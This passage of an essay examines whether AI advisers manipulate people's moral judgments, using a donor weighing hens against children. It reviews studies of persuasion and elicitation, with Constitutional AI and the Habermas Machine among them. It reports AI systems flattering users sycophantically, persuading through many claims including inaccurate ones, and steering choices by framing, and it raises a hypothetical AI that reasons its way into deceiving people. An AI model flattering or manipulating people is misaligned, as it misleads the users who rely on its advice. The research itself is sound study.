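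Manipulation might be influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which would explain what is wrong with hypnotizing someone. But the donor would think hard about whichever description came first, and she could give good reasons for either number. Only the effect of the order bypasses her reasoning. If that is enough to make the AI manipulative, nearly everyone is manipulative, because every explanation has to present something first. If it isn't enough, the AI is allowed to steer her to any number she could reach by thinking about accurate facts, which seems too permissive.

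Manipulation might instead be influence that a person would reject if she understood it. This definition suits an anti-realist because it doesn't require a fact about the right weight. The AI could tell the donor how each opening would affect her and ask whether she minds. She might say that she ought to have a hen's day in mind, or she might ask to hear both descriptions. But her reaction may depend on when she learns of the effect. If the description of the hen's day has already led her to choose a weight of a tenth, she may call it an education. If the description of the ward had led her to choose a hundredth, she might have called the description of the hen's day a sob story. So this definition still requires deciding which of her changing standards to use.

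Another possibility is that manipulation is influence aimed at the influencer's ends instead of those of the person influenced. This explains why people are warier of salesmen than of teachers. But someone who openly collects money for a cause pursues her own ends without necessarily manipulating anyone, and a loving parent can manipulate a child for the child's own good.

The accounts give different verdicts depending on how the AI decides where to begin.

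| How the AI decides | Does it bypass her reasoning? | Would she reject it if she understood? | Does it serve someone else's ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It begins with the ward because a poultry company pays its developer | Not clearly | Almost certainly | Yes |
| It begins with the hen because it predicts that she will later be gladder of that number | Not clearly | Depends on the donor | No |
| It tosses a coin | Not clearly | Yes, if she minds leaving the matter to chance | No |
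| It gives her both descriptions and tells her what it predicts | No | Probably not | No |

The last policy looks best on every account, and the AI could follow it once without much philosophical skill. But the AI would still have to put one description first, and a long conversation contains hundreds of choices about what to mention and how. The donor can't review them all, so the AI has to judge which ones she would want to know about, and that depends on what she would reject.

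For an anti-realist, the best guide of the three to what counts as manipulation seems to be which influences she would reject. Whose interests the influence serves is useful mainly as a warning sign, since people usually object when they learn that someone steered them for profit.

### Why the AI may be unable to ask

Carlsmith treats manipulation as the main exception to his view that people can survive most philosophical mistakes by AIs. He suspects that people would, on reflection, care a great deal about the difference between manipulation and fair influence, but thinks they don't understand it well. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, while emotional rhetoric is hard to classify. He expects advanced AIs to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers, so human experience won't help much in telling the two apart. A teacher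 who doesn't know which example will sway her class can choose one innocently, but an AI that knows how each example would affect them can't.

The AI may also be unable to settle the matter by asking, because the case is too complex to explain, there is no time, or the explanation would steer the answer. For example, to ask the donor whether it would be fair to begin with the hen, the AI has to describe the hen, and that description could influence the donor's answer.

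An AI that can't explain what it is about to do, or has no time to, can often avoid the problem by not acting, though inaction sometimes has drawbacks. Avoiding the problem is harder when every explanation influences the answer. If the AI refuses to discuss hens, the donor will base her decision on what the poultry salesman last told her. Telling the AI "don't manipulate me" doesn't help much, because it has to interpret the instruction before it can ask her what she meant. This is the strongest part of Carlsmith's argument, since it applies even to an AI that tries only to obey.

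Many of the important cases are also borderline, so a slight difference between the AI's concept of manipulation and people's could change which of them count. But Carlsmith's argument partly depends on a forecast of how well AIs will be able to steer people. Experiments can show how much existing systems already do this.

### Advice about moral dilemmas

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the first public version of ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of six such answers and asked them to judge one of the trolley cases, Switch or Push. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

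The advice changed people's verdicts in both cases, and in Push it reversed the majority verdict. It had almost the same effect whether or not participants knew it came from a chatbot. But Krügel and colleagues analyzed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because the rest couldn't correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. They planned this exclusion in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect if the people who remembered the advice were also the people it swayed.

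*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences in favor of either the selfish or the generous option. An AI wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a human philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

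In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an "AdviceAI" questions of their own, and it gave half of them useless answers. For example, it told someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and to keep at least three kinds of potted plant. The people who got useless answers rated the AI much lower than the others did. When it later gave sensible advice about one of the dilemmas, they said they were less willing to follow it, but there was no sign that the advice changed their answers any less.

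The third experiment tested whether the reasons mattered. AdviceAI gave 663 people a selfish recommendation with sensible reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel unappreciated. The sensible reasons were no more persuasive than the bare recommendation, which moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's advice when it seems good enough, rather than weighing its reasons.

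If so, much AI influence bypasses reasoning in one sense. But deferring to someone isn't always a failure to think. Most people sensibly take a physicist's word about exotic states of matter. The evidence for deference is also weaker than it first appears. The version without reasons still restated the dilemma, including the higher price online, which is most of the case for selling there, so some participants may have supplied the reason themselves.

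The donor would be worse off if she did defer. An AI that suggested a hundredth without explaining why might influence her as much as one that explained its suggestion, but it would give her no reasons to examine and perhaps reject.

People elsewhere seem to respond similarly. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move toward the AI's advice.

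### Persuasion compared with human experts

The AIs in these experiments gave short pieces of advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AIs that tried to change people's minds in conversation. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, participants exchanged text messages with either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

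The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AIs moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. A coaching tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place did not significantly improve their results.

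The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. AIs held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people moved, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

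It is hard to say whether this kind of influence bypasses reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of making more claims, and the data don't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a person finds convincing, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are ordinary ways of responding to reasons, while the third is closer to being impressed by the number of claims.

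Limiting the speed and length of an AI's replies would be an easy safeguard that requires no philosophy. It reduced the AIs' effect by about 4 points. But participants felt they had learned less from the slower AIs, so a limit on persuasion may also limit what the donor can learn about hens.

The fourth experiment was closer to the donor's situation. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that used to collect for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

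Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals a second time, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were not detectably more generous with a new £1 bonus.

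This fading helps protect most people who argue with chatbots, but it protects the donor less. If she signs her rule the day after talking to a persuasive AI, the rule will preserve the full effect long after it would have faded in her. She could protect herself by waiting several months and then reconsidering, which again requires no philosophy. Waiting also has a drawback, since an effect may fade because she has forgotten something true and important.

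The effect of a single conversation, which fades, also doesn't show what years of advice from the same AI would do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, notes that researchers would have to follow people through many dilemmas to learn whether those people eventually adopt an adviser's moral outlook.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in 11 AI models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the AIs sided with the poster 51% of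 the time. The tests took place in 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then studied the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two AIs over eight rounds of messages. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025), the researchers told one AI to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

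On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't reduce the effects.

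These differences don't show the effect of flattery alone, because there was no neutral AI for comparison. Part of the gap may exist because the disapproving AI made people feel guiltier than they otherwise would have. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral condition was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Suppose the donor says that people make too much fuss about hens, and the AI tells her that her view is balanced and realistic. If she had said that people make too little fuss, it would have praised that too. She asked for advice to get an outside opinion, so she would probably feel cheated if she found out. The AI has manipulated her, on the view that manipulation is influence a person would reject if she understood it.

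It is less clear that the AI has pursued anyone else's ends. Participants rated the approving AI's answers more highly and were 13% more willing to use it again. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so flattery can become more common and more profitable without anyone intending it. An account of manipulation that requires someone to aim at their own ends might therefore not count this flattery as manipulation.

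This result is also a problem for the idea that asking people is enough, because if developers ask users which AI they prefer, users may choose the one that tells them they are right. A defender of this idea can reply that people should first learn how the flattering AI works. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere, but they leave this for future research.

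### Whether people noticed

Participants were generally poor at recognizing the influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked people whether they would have judged the trolley case the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. Many may have been right, but the judgments people said they would have made on their own still differed according to which advice they had read. Because the advice was randomly assigned, those judgments should have been about the same across groups. Participants estimated that only 67% of the others would have judged the same way without advice.

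In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, the effect of the AI's advice varied greatly with the reasons the AI gave. Yet participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say that they would have given the same answer whatever the AI recommended.

People who talked to the flattering AI often described it as objective, fair or honest, about as often as people who talked to the critical one did. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

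Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and didn't ask them to guess. They did ask whether the other party had lied or made things up. The correlation between the answers and how many of the claims were inaccurate was only 0.05.

So we can't count on the donor to notice when an AI has influenced her, but she might not object to the influence if she learned of it. Someone who changed her mind about a policy after reading 37 facts might be happy to learn that the facts were the reason, provided they were true.

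### What a changed answer leaves open

These experiments provide good evidence that AIs can change people's moral and political judgments, often by several points on a 100-point scale. They don't show that the new judgments are worse. Cheng and colleagues say that sycophancy distorts judgment. For the imagined quarrels, they can at least cite the verdict of other Reddit users. An anti-realist can accept that a participant might come to share that verdict, but not that it is a fact she missed. The real quarrels had no outside verdict. The approving AI approved of everyone, including people who had behaved well, and the disapproving AI condemned those people too.

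For an anti-realist, a changed judgment is worse if the person would disown it once she understood how it came about. To test this, researchers would have to explain the influence to participants and then ask them again, as with framing effects. A participant who learned that her AI would have approved of anything might withdraw her rating, or she might equally say that the AI had helped her see that she was too hard on herself.

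The experiments also can't show that a philosophically competent AI would have done better, because none of the researchers asked an AI to help people reach judgments they would stand by. Most of the AIs were told to persuade, to approve or disapprove, or to argue for a particular option, while Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's answers to a general question. Comparing the good and bad versions of AdviceAI doesn't test competence either, since the bad version was designed to talk nonsense and both ultimately gave the same advice about the dilemma.

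### Whether competence makes a better manipulator

Philosophical competence might make an AI more dangerous to the donor. An AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones can choose the persuasive ones. If it understands which of her commitments conflict and what kinds of influence she would reject, it can also work out which commitment to press and what to hide from her.

The reply is that this argument is about the AI's disposition, which Carlsmith already regards as a bigger worry than its capability. A well-meaning AI would need the same skill to avoid the most misleading way to begin that would help a hostile AI find it. Without that skill, it could manipulate the donor by accident. It might begin with the children's ward because that seemed natural, and never realize that this choice had settled her answer.

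This reply is more convincing because AIs can probably be persuasive without being good at philosophy. The AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seem to have beaten the debaters mainly by making more claims more quickly, which requires much less skill than telling a good argument from a persuasive one. Keeping AIs philosophically incompetent would therefore give people little protection from persuasion, and it would make the AIs less able to recognize when they were being unfair.

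Still, the reply doesn't show that competence is safe. A bad disposition can do more harm in a more capable AI, so developers have a reason to make sure the disposition is good first, or at least not to let competence get far ahead of it. The disposition may also change as the AI gets better at philosophy. Carlsmith points out that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that honesty is misguided or that something else matters more, and start deceiving people.

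## Tests of elicitation methods and of models' moral reasoning

Most of the AIs in those experiments tried to change people's minds or please them. Other researchers have built AIs to find out what people think and help groups agree. If asking people is enough, asking should work best with these systems.

The best-known trials date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. A newer model would probably interview people better and write clearer summaries, but designers would still have to decide whom to ask and what to count as success.

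### Predicting one person's answers

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants took part in one of three tasks, which covered what online articles they would like to read, what email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

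GPT-4 interviewed some participants by either inventing specific cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview or paragraph to estimate how likely each person was to say yes to each case. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

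GPT-4 predicted people's answers about the bread better after interviewing them than with no information about them. Its predictions were also usually better after an interview than after a written paragraph, though the difference was not statistically significant in the bread task, where each method had only 20 to 30 participants. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

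Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 against people's verdicts on cases, so when a participant's written rule conflicted with their verdict, the rule counted as the mistake. One participant, for example, wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Siding with the verdict is sensible for email addresses, but less obviously right for the donor. If she says that equal pains count equally and then chooses to relieve the child's, she might want to correct either the principle or the choice. A designer who always sides with the verdict assumes that she should reach reflective equilibrium by revising only her principles.

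The scoring also rewards an AI for predicting what people say at the end of the session, even if they say it because of a false belief. That suits a study meant to predict people's answers rather than improve them, but a high score doesn't show that the AI has found answers people would keep.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. People who had talked to GPT-4 said yes to the new cases about as often as people who had written a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small, and shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out. At least one of GPT-4's questions, about the role of "societal systems and structures" in making people feel compelled to steal, could have influenced someone. A person who had been thinking only about the thief and the shopkeeper might well start thinking about poverty.

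### Combining many people's answers

Interviewing the donor doesn't settle what the AI should do when several people disagree. Developers face this problem on a large scale when they train one model for everybody.

Constitutional AI is a way of training a language model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model compares possible answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and developers use these comparisons to train it. Anthropic trained its Claude models on a constitution that a small group of developers compiled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to test what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles.

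In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave on the online platform Polis, and could add their own statements after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

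An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants. If 98% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one support a statement, 87% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64. A second statement, supported by 86% of each group, has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72, so only the second statement would get in.

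*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, but the scoring makes it hard for one large group to outvote another. The scoring gives less protection to people whose views are unusual within their own group.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did just as well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful and harmless. Participants had agreed more than one might expect. On a typical statement, the shares voting to agree and to disagree were about 75 percentage points apart.

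It is harder to say whether the model did what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, and they say such trade-offs will need much more human input and care. Suppose the public tells the donor's AI to be impartial and also to be humanity's helper. Both instructions would probably be popular, but her question is how much of one to give up for the other. Asking a thousand people for principles would still leave the AI to weigh those principles against each other, which is the part of the work that most requires philosophical competence.

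### Drafting a statement that a group accepts

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, answers one question at a time and lets people criticize the answer. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

In a typical session, five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system treated the predicted rankings as votes. The participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised drafts, and the participants voted again.

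In each of 75 groups, the researchers asked one member to act as mediator and write a rival statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. In other sessions, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

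People's own opinions also moved closer together. Within groups, the gap between the share who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of sessions, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read each other's opinions, without mediation, the gap didn't change. In divided groups, minority opinions made up 29% of the total on average, but the machine's revised statements gave them a weight of about 36%, so it wasn't simply siding with the majority.

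This is a considerable success for the method of asking people for their views, and it bears on whether those views converge when people reflect. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups' opinions tended to move in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, though opinion on Brexit didn't move at all. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

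The groups moved in a shared direction rather than at random, which is some evidence against Dai's fifth possibility, on which reflection diverges. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory, the participants came from one country, and the same AI mediated every group.

The donor's three trustees could use a system like this to settle on a weight, but the machine doesn't check facts. If all three believe that hens barely feel pain, the statement will probably reflect that belief, and they may all endorse it. The online assembly also had no expert testimony, which citizens' assemblies usually hear. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement, and think the machine should be one part of a larger process.

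Someone also has to choose how the system counts votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the machine, explains that researchers tried several rules in an earlier version. These ranged from a utilitarian rule, which counts everybody's preferences equally, to one inspired by Rawls, which considers only the most dissatisfied person.

| Statement | Ratings | Total | Lowest rating |
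|---|---|---|---|
| "A hen's pain counts a tenth as much as a child's." | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 1 |
| "The foundation should take the pain of animals seriously." | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule picks the first statement and the Rawlsian rule picks the second, which nobody much dislikes but which doesn't specify a weight for the trustees to use. The essay warns that, with large numbers of people, a system that aims for endorsement might similarly produce short, bland statements.

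One remedy it suggests is to divide a thousand people among a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters of tables. If each level adopted the view of its majority, 216 people in the right seats could defeat the other 784, because six people would control a table, six tables a cluster, and six clusters the whole. The risk is probably smaller than this because the machine looks for common ground rather than a bare majority, but someone would still have to decide who sits with whom.

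### Asking which values are wiser

In moral graph elicitation, participants say directly which changes in values they consider improvements. This makes it closer than the other methods to a search for what people would choose on reflection, since a group can agree on a statement without anyone thinking that their values have improved.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

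A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each participant what an AI should consider when it replies. If someone offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things that someone with that value looks for when choosing. The participant could edit the card until it seemed right. Almost all participants (97%) finished with a card.

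GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people think value B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, C gains from B's support as well as its own.

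Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser than an old one if a person who learns to choose by the new one no longer needs the old one. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. Suppose the donor begins with the value of putting children first and later finds that what she cared about was protecting those who can't protect themselves. She might say that she had meant the second value all along. An anti-realist can accept this account of wisdom, because comparing the two values in this way doesn't require any moral truth beyond them.

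After the process, 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises like the one behind the public constitution, and moral graph elicitation got higher ratings on every relevant question.

There was also weak evidence that the method can recognize experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. Among women who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was one the researchers named "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one question. The researchers also decided whose experience counted as expertise when they checked the result, and someone who believes a fetus is a person might have chosen differently.

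The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants mostly agreed that it was. But GPT-4 could write stories about two people who change in opposite directions, and a reader might find both of them wiser. For example, a man who always put people before animals could visit a battery farm and learn to notice suffering wherever it occurs, while a woman who treated all suffering alike could nurse a sick child and learn what people owe to those close to them.

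If people endorsed stories in both directions, the arrows would form a loop. The graph contained only one small loop. That would be impressive if participants had read stories in both directions, but much less so if GPT-4 had picked the direction for them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

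A values card would also be of limited use to the donor's trustees. They might learn from it to notice whether an animal is trying to escape, or whether a child has anyone else to turn to, but not how many hens should count as much as one child. This imprecision may be a deliberate strength in a method meant to guide conversations, but a permanent rule for dividing money needs to be more exact.

### Whether the designers' choices mattered

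The designers of all four methods made philosophical decisions before they asked anyone anything. They tested the effects of only some of them.

| Method | What the designers decided first | Evidence on whether it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | A verdict on a case outranks a stated rule, and predicting present answers is success | They compared styles of question, but used present answers as the standard throughout |
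| Public constitution | Who the public is, which statements are relevant, how to measure consensus, and that the model will settle conflicts | They trained a model on only one public constitution, though they argue that their own 21 statements made little difference |
| Habermas Machine | Endorsement is the goal, everyone's vote has equal weight, and fact-checking happens elsewhere | The simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements |
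| Moral graph | Slogans and rules are not values, what "wiser" means, and that support passes along a chain | The ranking of "Informed Autonomy" depended on whether support passed along a chain |

A defender of elicitation can point out that ordinary researchers made these decisions without anyone settling metaethics first, and the methods still worked. Participants understood what they were doing, often agreed, and mostly approved of the result. This is good evidence that people can build useful systems before solving the philosophical problems.

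The designers supplied some philosophical competence themselves, so the results are not evidence that the process needs none. Klingefjord and colleagues took their accounts of values and wisdom from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Huang and colleagues drew on theories of voting and deliberation, and they list the points where they had to use their own judgment. Participants then answered the questions that these choices produced.

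Approval at the end of a session is also a limited test. A participant may approve of a statement because it is fair, or because she has just spent fifteen minutes helping to write it. To check the second possibility, Tessler and colleagues gave some people revised statements from a version of the machine that hadn't seen their criticisms. People still preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account. Researchers could also show people which statement would have won under a different voting rule and ask whether they still preferred their own.

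### Grading answers that have no key

The public constitution left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the constitution's success depends partly on how well models reason about such conflicts. This is hard to test because examiners have no agreed answers to compare with the model's.

Some tests use only cases where almost everyone agrees. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a collection called ETHICS, which includes a sentence about pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground, with "Unacceptable" as the approved answer. Such cases can reveal a serious problem in a model, but a model that gets them right may still be no help with disputed questions, such as those about hens. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that collections of this kind mostly contain simple situations, unlike the ambiguous questions people bring to chatbots.

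The alternative is to grade how a model reaches its answer. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates "procedural and pluralistic" moral reasoning rather than outcomes alone. This suits an anti-realist, because they can still find mistakes in a moral argument, such as one about hens.

Some of those mistakes are easy to grade. An examiner can check a model's facts, inferences and consistency without deciding how much a hen counts morally, so a model that concludes "a tenth" and one that concludes "a thousandth" could both pass.

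Other parts of the grading depend on the examiner's own moral views. Suppose she gives a point for considering how many animals each grant would help, but none for considering whether people owe more to their own species. A model that reasons like a utilitarian will then tend to score better than one that reasons about loyalty. Even if she gives a point for each, she has to decide which other considerations earn points. She would presumably leave out the color of the hens' feathers, because in her moral view it doesn't matter.

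The verdict can also influence the grade indirectly. Bentham's Bulldog wants examiners to grade competence rather than agreement, but allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning. For example, a model that concludes the Earth is flat must have made a serious mistake in its reasoning. That is reasonable, but examiners disagree about which moral conclusions are as wrong as a flat Earth. One examiner might think the claim that a hen's pain counts as much as a child's is that wrong, while another might believe it.

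Developers could have examiners with opposing views grade the same arguments, and trust a grade more when the examiners agree. This would work less well across philosophical traditions. An examiner trained in analytic philosophy to value explicit premises and clear definitions would probably fail an essay in the style of Jacques Derrida, and an admirer of Derrida might fail an analytic essay. The two examiners share no standard for deciding which grades are right, and an anti-realist about philosophical method will doubt that such a standard exists.

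Graders can be wrong about easier things too, such as the quality of a written statement. In the Habermas Machine study, 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and less illogical than those of the human mediators. But the machine's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, and participants' ratings of quality depended partly on length. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Anyone who grades moral reasoning by its apparent quality would need a similar check, because models can easily produce long answers that sound careful.

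AI may be able to help with the grading. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites research in which people found more flaws in summaries of a text when a model pointed out possible ones. A model could likewise tell an examiner that an argument about hens assumes that pain grows with brain size. But readers can check a summary against the original text, whereas an examiner told by the model that an argument neglects loyalty to one's species has to judge for herself whether that is a flaw.

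This matters more as models improve. If they learn to sound careful faster than they learn to reason carefully, high grades will encourage people to trust them with the questions whose answers are hardest to check.

For an anti-realist, the closest substitute for a correct answer may be the answer the donor would stand by later. Developers could adapt the interview experiment to test this. Several AIs would each help a different group of donors choose a weight. Six months later, other advisers would give the donors the best case against their choice and explain how the first AI had influenced them. The developers would then compare how many donors in each group rejected the weight they had chosen. More donors should do so if their AI had exploited a false belief or a flattering story than if it had helped them think.

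The test would need real donors. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, GPT-4 imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on questions about stealing bread. The test would also reward an AI for making its donors stubborn, so developers would have to check that the donors could still change their minds about other things. Someone would also have to decide what the best case against a tenth is, and there is no answer key for that question either.
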